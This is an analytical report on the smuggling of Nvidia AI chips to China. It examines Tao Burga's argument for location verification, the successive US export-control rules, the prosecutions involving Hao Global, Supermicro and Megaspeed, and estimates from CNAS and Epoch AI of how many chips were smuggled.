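# Tao Burga's analysis of AI chip smuggling to China and its scale

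## The export controls and the dispute over smuggling

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips, which companies use by the thousand to train and run large AI models. The aim is to limit China's compute, the computing power available for that work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Some chips still reach China through smuggling, which here means moving controlled chips to a buyer or country in breach of those rules. Analysts, officials and chip companies disagree about how the smuggling works, how large it is and how much it matters.

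Tao Burga, a Technology Fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, holds that AI chip smuggling to China is extensive, and he attributes it to the US government's inability to see where chips go after export. He is the sole author of *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), a policy proposal on rebuilding.tech. With Tim Fist and Vivek Chilukuri he wrote *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank. IFP's *Tao Burga* page also lists reports on the H20 (April 2025), Blackwell (October 2025) and Hopper (December 2025) chips, which deal more with legal sales to China than with illegal ones. A small circle of people produced this work and the CNAS report on smuggling, Grunewald and Fist (2025), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. Fist directs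 emerging technology policy at IFP, and Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Burga was once a fellow.

### The chips and the units

Most of the argument concerns graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, which names its chips by generation. The Hopper generation includes the H100, which dates from 2022; the H200, which has the same processing performance but more memory; and the H20, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market to stay under US limits. The B300 is the top chip in the newer Blackwell generation. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported talk in 2025 of a B30A for China with about half the B300's performance. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips mostly in integrated systems of up to 72 GPUs.

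BIS sets its limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Burga's proposal discusses an annual allowance of 26.9 million TPP per firm, which at 15,800 TPP per chip gives the 1,700 H100s he quotes.

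Analysts add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total processing performance. B300-equivalents work the same way, with the B300 as the unit. IFP counts one B300 as about 3.8 H100s, so 10,000 smuggled B300s are about 38,000 H100-equivalents. These measures leave out memory, so they understate how well the H20 runs trained models, a task in which memory speed often matters more than processing performance.

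### How the controls have changed

The 2022 rules covered China and a few other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS reviewed applications to sell high-end chips there with a presumption of denial, which amounted to a ban. In October 2023 it tightened the performance limits, restricting chips that Nvidia had modified to meet the original limits, and extended the license requirement to several dozen more countries. From that November, the requirement also applied to companies headquartered in China, wherever in the world they took delivery.

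In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into tiers and, by Burga's count, left only 18 free of any restriction. The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A month earlier, it had begun to require a license for Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on its inventory, and *Nvidia's CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion* (Sternlicht, 2025) attributes the $10.5 billion to lost revenue.

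BIS then loosened its policy. Since January 15, 2026, it has judged applications to sell chips about as powerful as the H200 to China case by case, under strict conditions. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) lists them. A chip must have a TPP below 21,000, about 1.3 times that of an H100. Shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must test each consignment. By IFP's conversion rate, a B30A would have a TPP of about 30,000, well over the limit. The change applies only to direct exports from the United States, so applications to re-export such a chip to China from another country, such as Malaysia, still face a presumption of denial.

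The withdrawal of the 2025 framework had left some confusion about whether sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad needed licenses. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that they did, and had since 2023. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *The U.S. is closing a loophole* that chips had moved through this gap for about a year. This affects any count of smuggled chips because, on BIS's reading, unlicensed sales to those subsidiaries broke the rules throughout, though a trader might have thought the framework's withdrawal made them legal.

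In the latest change, on November 19, 2026, BIS issued a rule that formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. The new rule added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying US-owned buyers. BIS cited the risk of diversion, in which chips leave their declared buyer or destination. The rule also restricts remote access, the renting of chips in data centers abroad, and BIS (2026) presented this restriction as the rule's main purpose. In 2025, Burga had proposed tighter limits for a list of suspected diversion hotspots that included all of these countries except Brazil. His list also included India and the Philippines, which BIS did not single out.

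### Burga's case

"Extensive smuggling shows that AI chip export controls are being easily circumvented," Burga wrote in the rebuilding.tech proposal. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) gives his explanation, from May 2025, that BIS had "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

Burga's working paper with Fist and Chilukuri describes how smugglers evade the controls. Exporters check buyers against a BIS list of banned organizations, but a smuggler can get around the list with a shell company, a firm with little or no real business that hides who is buying. Setting one up online takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, while investigators can take years to expose it and add it to the list. Burga valued 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, so using a shell company to order them would add about a hundredth of one percent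 to the bill.

Unlike people who simply want tougher rules, Burga worries that smuggling makes the controls spread too widely. Because officials cannot tell an honest buyer in Singapore from a front company, they have to restrict everyone in Singapore, and then everyone in the next country that smugglers try. He thinks evidence of smuggling is part of the reason the controls spread from a handful of countries in 2022 to most of the world in 2025. In his view, this hurts American firms and gives foreign buyers a reason to design American parts out of their systems. He would let exporters sell more chips to doubtful destinations if the chips have security features such as location verification. In the version he favors, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Burga grants that a smuggler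 can take a chip offline, but argues that the missing replies would alert BIS.

Burga calls the smuggling "extensive", but if nobody can see where the chips go, nobody can directly count the missing ones. His claim therefore has to rest on court cases, press investigations and estimates by others. The proposal includes no figure of its own for the number of smuggled chips.

### Nvidia's case, before and after December 2026

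Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed in May 2025. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he told Bloomberg News in Taipei, in an interview that Fortune carried. He argued that a Grace Blackwell system, which weighs nearly two tons and sells for millions of dollars, could not be slipped across a border unnoticed, and that Nvidia's customers know the rules and police themselves. Nvidia had also responded that month to the AI developer Anthropic, which had cited smuggling cases involving a fake pregnancy and a load of lobsters. The company called such stories "tall tales", according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026).

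Huang also made a broader argument against the controls that does not depend on the denial. "Export control was a failure," he said at a trade show the same month, and Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025) reports his claim that the restrictions had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 to 50 percent. If the controls mainly send customers to Chinese rivals, stricter enforcement makes things worse. Nvidia and the industry's trade bodies resisted mandatory location tracking on similar grounds. Nvidia insisted that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors, and the trade bodies told Congress that the location verification requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act were "burdensome" and needed a feasibility review first. Foreign customers who distrust a tracked American chip can buy from the Chinese company Huawei if they accept a weaker product.

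The argument about weight was always weak, because it applies to the newest rack-sized systems and has little bearing on H100s. Vendors were selling those openly at a market in Shenzhen, according to New York Times reporting cited by Transformer. Heavy systems can also be shipped as ordinary freight under false papers. By June 2026, a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website presented Huang's "no evidence" claim alongside two federal smuggling cases.

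Huang has since given up the claim. During more than 11 hours of questioning by House members on December 1, 2026, he conceded that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but answered much of the rest with "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, also quotes him as saying "It was not a lie" in response to the charge that he had misled the public earlier.

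Nvidia now bases its defense on what it knew about its customers. In his written testimony to senators, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China or would do so. He said the same of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer at the center of the hearings. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that Nvidia had deployed software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect it. He did not say in the statement how many chips the software covers or whether BIS sees the results, so it is hard to tell how far the software addresses Burga's 2025 complaint.

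This defense is much closer to Burga's account than Nvidia's old position was. If Nvidia did not know where its chips were going, despite having compliance staff and inspecting customers' data centers, BIS is unlikely to have known more. But Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned Nvidia about Megaspeed. If those letters contain clear warnings, they would weaken both Nvidia's defense and Burga's account, because the problem in the Megaspeed case would have been less a lack of information than a failure to act on it.

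### Smuggling as a secondary matter

Other analysts accept that smuggling happens but doubt that it decides whether the controls work. In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, a comment published in April 2026, the London institute Chatham House calls chip smuggling "reportedly widespread". It predicts that controls on their own will largely fail, mainly because they rest on "a hardware-centric approach to AI capabilities" that the technology has outgrown. Developers now get much of their improvement from better algorithms and model designs, and countries gain from using AI widely as well as from building the largest model. Chatham House would add other controls, such as checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud.

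Its chief example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. Singapore has charged three men with fraud in a case that reportedly involves chips smuggled to DeepSeek, which complicates the example. The premise about algorithms can also support the opposite conclusion. Burga, Fist and Chilukuri also expect a dangerous capability to need less hardware each year, but they infer that the controls must keep growing to have the same effect. On that reasoning, a smuggled chip is worth more over time.

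Another argument for treating smuggling as secondary is that the controls still constrain China despite it. Chatham House grants that they limit the computing resources of Chinese companies. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and cited an IFP estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. With a gap that large, China stays short of compute even with extensive smuggling. But the shortage also makes smuggling profitable, and because domestic supply is so small, smuggled chips can be a large part of the total. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) would make them roughly a third.

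Nvidia now concedes that smuggling occurs, but three points remain in dispute. The first is whether chips get out through buyers whose deception nobody could have detected, or through customers that Nvidia and BIS had reason to suspect. The second is how many chips are smuggled. Burga calls the quantity extensive but doesn't give a number. The third is how much computing power the smuggled chips add to what China makes, buys legally or rents abroad.

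## How chips reach Chinese buyers: shell companies, third countries and the court cases

Burga's account of how chips get out centers on a license exception called Low Processing Performance (LPP). LPP, part of the January 2025 framework, let a firm in a partly restricted country receive up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license. The limit applied to each firm, not to the country as a whole, so a smuggler who wanted 10,000 H100s could split the order among six cheap shell companies. In his proposal on rebuilding.tech, Burga predicted that LPP would "likely prove to be the weakest link" in the controls.

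The LPP exception almost certainly no longer exists. The November 2026 rule that rescinded most of the framework also removed "a number of license exceptions", according to Morrison Foerster. The law firm doesn't name LPP among them, but the only exception it says was kept is one for chip manufacturing.

Even without the LPP exception, smugglers had a wider loophole in practice than the one Burga described. For the year and a half in which BIS left the framework unenforced, most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand did not need a license, so they did not need an exception either. A shell company there could order far more than 1,700 chips a year because no cap applied to it.

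BIS closed much of this gap with the license requirements it added in November. They are stricter than Burga's proposal in one respect, because he would have let a firm in Malaysia buy 200 chips a year without a license. But US-owned buyers still don't need a license if the exporter reports the sale, and how easily a smuggler could pose as such a buyer depends on what BIS checks. This exclusion could matter a good deal, because several people US prosecutors have charged with smuggling chips ran American companies.

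### Burga's list and his remedy

Burga wanted tighter limits for places where he thought diversion was likely. He started with BIS country groups D:1 and D:4, which the United States had already put under chip controls in October 2023 over concerns about national security and missile proliferation. He added six Asian countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and India, citing "modeling that indicates they may be hotspots for AI chip diversion". He does not name the modeling in the text, so a reader can't tell what data went into it or whether India looked as suspect as Malaysia. He left out Taiwan as "a key strategic ally", a diplomatic reason that has no bearing on how many chips are diverted from there. He expected BIS to revise the list once it could use chips with location verification to see where diversion happens.

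Burga proposed cutting the annual limit for firms in those places from 1,700 to 200 H100-equivalents, while keeping the higher limit for chips with a "High Security" certificate from BIS. To earn the certificate, a manufacturer would have to show either that it and BIS could check regularly, for instance every month, that a chip had not moved to a forbidden destination, or that the chip would lose much of its usefulness if it did. Tampering would have to be expensive or leave traces. His draft rule would accept location verification from 60 days after publication, because advanced chips already have the functions it needs. The method locates a chip to within tens or hundreds of miles, which is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai. Burga thinks faking locations at scale would be very hard, since a smuggler might have to extract a secret key from every chip. He still wouldn't let certified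 chips go to China, where a determined state might defeat the safeguards.

Lowering the cap to 200 chips per firm would do little on its own. A smuggler who wants 10,000 H100s would need 50 shell companies instead of six, but at $5,000 each, they would cost $250,000, or 0.1% of a $250 million order. The lower cap would also mean that more new customers have to get past a seller without arousing suspicion. It therefore depends on sellers vetting their customers carefully, and some of the court cases suggest that people at the sellers were helping the smugglers.

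None of the large prosecutions can test Burga's prediction about LPP, because most of the conduct that prosecutors describe took place between 2023 and 2025, before the framework existed or while it was barely in force. The cases are better evidence on his broader claims about front companies and transit countries.

### Purchases inside the United States

The Department of Justice described the guilty pleas from Operation Gatekeeper, an American investigation, in a December 2025 press release, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using false paperwork about what the goods were and who would receive them. The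 chips went to mainland China, Hong Kong and other destinations, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing due in February 2026.

Prosecutors charged two other men, whose cases were pending when the press release came out. According to the complaint against one of them, the conspirators obtained chips through straw purchasers, people who buy on behalf of someone else. These buyers allegedly claimed the chips were for US customers or for countries where no license was needed. Workers at American warehouses then relabeled the chips with the name of a fake company, and the export papers described them as generic computer parts.

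The false buyers and the fake company largely fit Burga's analysis. But his argument concerns foreign firms that order chips from abroad, while the conspirators here allegedly got many of the chips as domestic goods, which were not subject to a license requirement or annual cap. In about eight months, the scheme handled nearly four times the $42.5 million that LPP would have allowed a foreign firm in a year.

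FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, treats domestic buying as a general weakness in the export controls. Chinese firms operating in the United States can freely buy chips that require a license to export to China, so prosecutors have no case until someone tries to export them. The brief also cites November 2025 charges against four people accused of running a Florida front company. Chinese firms allegedly wired the company $4 million to buy Nvidia chips and export them illegally.

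American purchases may even be the main route. In *No Red Flags*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say they believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source of restricted chips in China. The supporting detail is only for paying subscribers, so the claim is hard to assess. The prosecutions can't settle it either. Domestic schemes are probably overrepresented among them, because American investigators can reach a warehouse in Texas much more easily than a trader in Kuala Lumpur.

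If SemiAnalysis is right, location verification will help only if chips sold in the United States have it too. Burga's main proposal rewards manufacturers for adding it to chips bound for doubtful destinations, which might leave chips sold domestically unchanged. He also says it would be reasonable to require it on all export-grade chips. That requirement would have been more useful than the rewards against the smuggling in the Gatekeeper case, because Hsu exported standard H100s and H200s.

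### Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand

Burga's list of transit countries has proved fairly accurate. At the end of September 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, a California man they accuse of smuggling more than $300 million worth of AI servers to China in 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors say Lui used a company called Earthmade Computer to send the servers to Malaysia and Singapore, where no license was necessary, and that false paperwork hid their onward journey (Popa 2026, *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*). Sending goods through a third country on the way to their real destination is called transshipment. Lui faces three charges, including smuggling and money laundering conspiracy, and no court has yet ruled on them.

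In a smaller case, US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to buy millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* refers to chips that the defendants "sought", so the case is better evidence that smugglers see Thailand as a usable route than that these chips reached China.

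Trade statistics, which don't depend on whom prosecutors catch, point to the same region. China records imports by the country that made the goods, while Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to. If a server goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, China therefore counts it as an import from Taiwan, and Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

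The customs category also covers ordinary servers that China may buy freely, so that gap does not measure smuggling. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines and about right for AI servers. This gives some support to Indonesia's place on Burga's list, though none of the main prosecutions involves a route through the country. The cases do not support including India or the Philippines.

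### Taiwan and the suppliers' own staff

The largest case by value involves Taiwan, which Burga had left off his list. On March 19, 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro Computer, an American maker of AI servers, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* puts the value of the servers at $2.5 billion.

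According to FDD, prosecutors allege that in 2024 and 2025 the three shipped servers to Taiwan and Southeast Asia before passing them on to Chinese customers, and that some went through the company's own Taiwan office. The defendants also allegedly set out dummy servers with false serial numbers in American warehouses to mislead inspectors. As of March, Liaw and a second defendant were in custody awaiting trial, and the third was a fugitive. Prosecutors did not name the company in the indictment.

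Nvidia responded to the charges by calling the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective" and pointing out that it provides no service or support for smuggled systems. The arrests show that enforcement can work, but if the allegations are true, the scheme ran into a second year and grew far larger than the other cases before anyone stopped it.

Five months later, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people, including Super Micro employees, with illegally selling high-end AI servers to Chinese customers. They described a Taiwan-based senior manager at Nvidia as the "central figure" in a scheme involving 130 B300 servers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report, calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports. Like the earlier charges, these have not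 been proven in court.

Both cases count against Burga's decision to exclude Taiwan. Many of Nvidia's chips and servers come from factories there, so a smuggler on the island can get hardware near the start of the supply chain. An annual cap on a Malaysian firm's imports has no effect on servers that go from Taiwan to China without a Malaysian buyer.

The alleged role of insiders is a bigger problem for the shell-company argument. In Burga's account, a smuggler deceives a seller who has no quick way to identify a shell company. If the prosecutors are right, some people at the sellers knew where the servers were going. Better blacklists and stricter customer checks would then have been less effective, because colleagues of the people doing the checks were helping the smugglers.

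Location verification is less vulnerable to this kind of fraud. Burga's draft rule requires that both BIS and the exporter be able to check where a chip is, so a dishonest manager's word would not be enough. Dummy servers that might fool an inspector checking boxes and serial numbers could not send the reply that only the real chip can give.

### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed dispute is mostly about what Nvidia and the US government already knew. Alice Huang founded the company, which rents out AI computing power, in Singapore in 2023. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia approved the company within four days of its founding and later sold more to it than to any other customer in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang, who is not related to her but had an undisclosed relationship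 with her, has testified that he did not believe she was a spy. The four-day approval suggests that a new company could pass Nvidia's checks about as fast as Burga feared, although Megaspeed grew into much more than a shell company.

In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. The equipment included a GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of Nvidia's top Blackwell GPUs, which Bloomberg traced to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. A Chinese company called Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). Chinese records also list a GB200 server at the site, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell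 Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026).

Gigabyte responded on November 30 that the rack was a licensed sample it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) notes that the rack's route from Malaysia to Shanghai remains unconfirmed, and the loan records do not prove that Megaspeed moved it. One rack is a tiny quantity, but it is the kind of two-ton system that Jensen Huang had said in 2025 nobody could slip across a border. If Gigabyte's account is right, the rack ended up in China even though the shipment was licensed. This illustrates Burga's complaint, because a license records where a rack is supposed to go, but officials cannot use it to see where the rack goes next.

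The rest of the affair fits his account less well, because both Nvidia and the government had suspicions early on. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, the same month Huang publicly denied there was any evidence of diversion. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own block list. According to Gioino, Nvidia told the Financial Times that it did so voluntarily and that the government had not formally restricted sales to Megaspeed.

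Nvidia's block on Megaspeed does not seem to have worked. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it cut the firm off, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Huang's Senate testimony may help explain why. "We sell chips to computer companies," he said (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026), and a blocked customer might still find a server maker or reseller willing to supply it.

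Huang's testimony revealed little about what Nvidia had checked. In the statement he prepared for his House interview on December 1, he wrote that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Under questioning, he could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. He recalled thinking the company had "good operations", and he repeatedly referred questions about compliance to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority that is openly hostile to him. On December 4, the committee chairmen released the full transcript of the interview, which Huang gave under oath.

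By the time of the Senate hearing on December 3, Huang was describing his belief in the past tense. "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China," he wrote, adding that he had seen recent reports that raised more questions and that Nvidia was still investigating. The affair has led to investigations and hearings, but no convictions so far.

Members of the administration are also blaming each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has faulted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. When BIS announced its November rule, it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text, which suggests that the White House no longer trusted Lutnick's department to handle the matter alone. Location data from Megaspeed's chips might have confirmed the investigators' suspicion in 2025, but somebody at the Commerce Department would still have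 had to act on it.

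## How many chips have been smuggled

Burga's work comes closest to estimating the number of smuggled chips in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), an Institute for Progress report he wrote with Tim Fist and two others. In the scenarios with smuggling, they assume that China smuggles 4% of US-designed AI chips. They derived this share from a CNAS estimate that Grunewald and Fist had published four months earlier. It put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Fist worked on both reports, so the 4% is an extension of the CNAS estimate, not an independent one.

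### The estimate for 2024

In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. In 2025, their median estimate for 2024 was eleven times higher. The smuggling cases known in 2023 mostly involved tens of chips, but between the two estimates reporters found brokers selling hundreds or thousands of H100s at a time.

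The two researchers also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for banned chips. Some sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and several sellers may be offering the same chips. But the largest deals probably never appear on a public website.

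The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each unknown from a plausible range, calculates a total, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible totals. The simulation covers two smuggling routes.

In one, many small vendors in China sell chips that shell companies have bought abroad. Grunewald and Fist assume 38 to 150 vendors, centered on the roughly 70 that the Wall Street Journal counted in July 2024 (its reporters verified 25 of them). They assume that the average vendor sells between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month, which gives about 117,000 chips a year, close to the published median. The full range runs from under 8,000 to 1.8 million chips a year. Most of that spread comes from the estimate of monthly sales, which is based on a handful of press interviews.

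In the other route, a real cloud company in South or Southeast Asia buys chips in bulk and sends some on to China. The model allows for one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99% of them. The cap on orders is a guess at how many chips a smuggler could buy without making the news.

Grunewald and Fist put a 75% chance on large-scale smuggling in 2024 having relied only on small vendors, a 20% chance on it having also relied on bulk orders by seemingly legitimate buyers, and a 5% chance on their whole framework being wrong. The 20% now looks low, because if the allegations about Supermicro and Megaspeed are true, the largest known operations involved such bulk orders. Giving that route more weight would raise the estimate of how many chips were smuggled. However, Grunewald and Fist also think they underestimated how hard smuggling is, because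 they modeled how it could succeed but not how it could fail.

They report that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in 2024 and arrived within weeks, which would suggest a plentiful supply. But in one of their examples, a Chinese company paid $120 million for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip, twice the price that Burga's proposal implies. The cost of the servers explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

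### From 140,000 chips to 4% of production

Burga and his co-authors treat all 140,000 chips as H100s, equivalent to 37,000 B300s. Using data from Epoch AI, a research group, they estimate Nvidia's 2024 output at 554,000 B300-equivalents. Nvidia used about 60% of the capacity for CoWoS, a packaging process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that nearly all US-designed AI chips need. Dividing 554,000 by 0.6 gives a total of 923,000 B300-equivalents for all US chip designers, and 37,000 is 4% of that. The Institute for Progress expects production to reach 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026. If China still smuggles 4%, it gets 276,000 B300-equivalents, or about 1.05 million H100-equivalents.

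All the known smuggling involves Nvidia chips, but excluding other companies' chips from the calculation doesn't change the result much. The smuggled chips were 6.7% of Nvidia's 2024 production, and 6.7% of its expected 2026 production is 290,000 B300-equivalents.

The assumption that every chip was an H100 matters more. Smugglers also sold the older A100, which has about a third of the H100's processing performance. Using the CNAS model's code, Epoch AI puts the median at 103,000 H100-equivalents after adjusting for the A100s' lower performance. That lowers the smuggled share to 2.9% and the projection for 2026 to about 200,000 B300-equivalents.

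Holding the share constant means that smuggling grows as fast as production, about 7.5-fold in two years. This sounds aggressive, but it holds up reasonably well through 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates are 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. Set against the production figures in the Blackwell report, these come to roughly 4.5% and 3.5%. (The match is approximate, because Epoch AI compares chips only on 8-bit operations, which can change how much a Blackwell chip counts for.)

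It's harder to say whether the share stayed constant in 2026. Burga and his co-authors applied the 4% to a scenario in which the United States bans all AI chip exports to China, but BIS began considering H200 licenses in January, which should have reduced demand for smuggled Hopper chips. The arrests that year may also have disrupted some large operations. However, Chinese buyers who want top Blackwell chips in their own data centers still can't import them legally, so they have as much reason to smuggle as before.

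The biggest weakness is using a median to stand for such a wide range. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 smuggled H100s would have been 0.3% of 2024 production, which projects to about 20,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. An illustrative figure of 300,000, within "several hundred thousand", would have been 8.6%, which projects to about 590,000. Burga and his co-authors include a scenario with no smuggling, but none in which smugglers take more than 4%.

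### Epoch AI's two methods

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. It combines evidence of diversion with evidence of resale inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two kinds of evidence should lead to similar totals.

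To estimate diversion, Epoch AI added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It left out attempts known to have failed. In the Hao Global case, for example, it counted only the 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China. It then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

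The scaling depends on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10 to 80%, although a note in the same report gives the top of the range as 60%. Its guess draws on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It reasons that smugglers are often repeat offenders, and catching one can reveal years of earlier deals.

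This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. At a 25% detection rate, that implies that about 130,000 H100-equivalents in the alleged cases reached China, less than half of the total alleged. The same cases would give a total of about 165,000 at a detection rate of 80%, or 1.3 million at 10%. Nobody has good evidence on whether chip smuggling is as easy to detect as tax evasion, so the data can't narrow the estimate much.

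The true number could therefore be lower or higher than the alleged total of nearly 300,000. It could be lower because courts have not ruled on most of the allegations and some diverted chips may not have reached China. It could be higher because other shipments went unnoticed. Epoch AI thinks it "almost certain" that the true total is higher, but about 90% of the alleged total comes from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case, the indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth did.

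The Megaspeed figure is even less certain. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could find only about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips the company had imported. Epoch AI listed the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents, though its model included the possibility that none had gone to China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since visited more warehouses and says it has identified "substantially" all of the chips. Nvidia has not said how many it found there, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

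Other new evidence would raise the total. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that Alice Huang helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than in all of Epoch AI's cases combined. The claim comes from two people who know her, and it's unclear how many of these chips were among Megaspeed's purchases.

To estimate resale, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by sales per vendor, as Grunewald and Fist did. It uses their range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and a wider one, 20 to 200, for 2025, when reporters wrote less about the market. It also allows for much larger vendors between April and July 2025, when the United States was blocking sales of the H20. The Financial Times found that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips in China in those months, nearly $400 million of it through one seller.

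Selling banned chips isn't illegal in China, so vendors can advertise and reporters can find them. But some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through visible sellers and scales up its resale figure accordingly. Its median estimate of the total is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The rough agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if they were fully separate. Both use some of the same press reports, and the Financial Times may have described some of the same servers as the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI also combines the methods by averaging their random draws, which, as it acknowledges, raises the median and narrows the interval. As a result, the combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than that of either method alone. For someone who trusts the court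 cases more than the vendor counts, 180,000, the lower bound from the diversion evidence, is still plausible.

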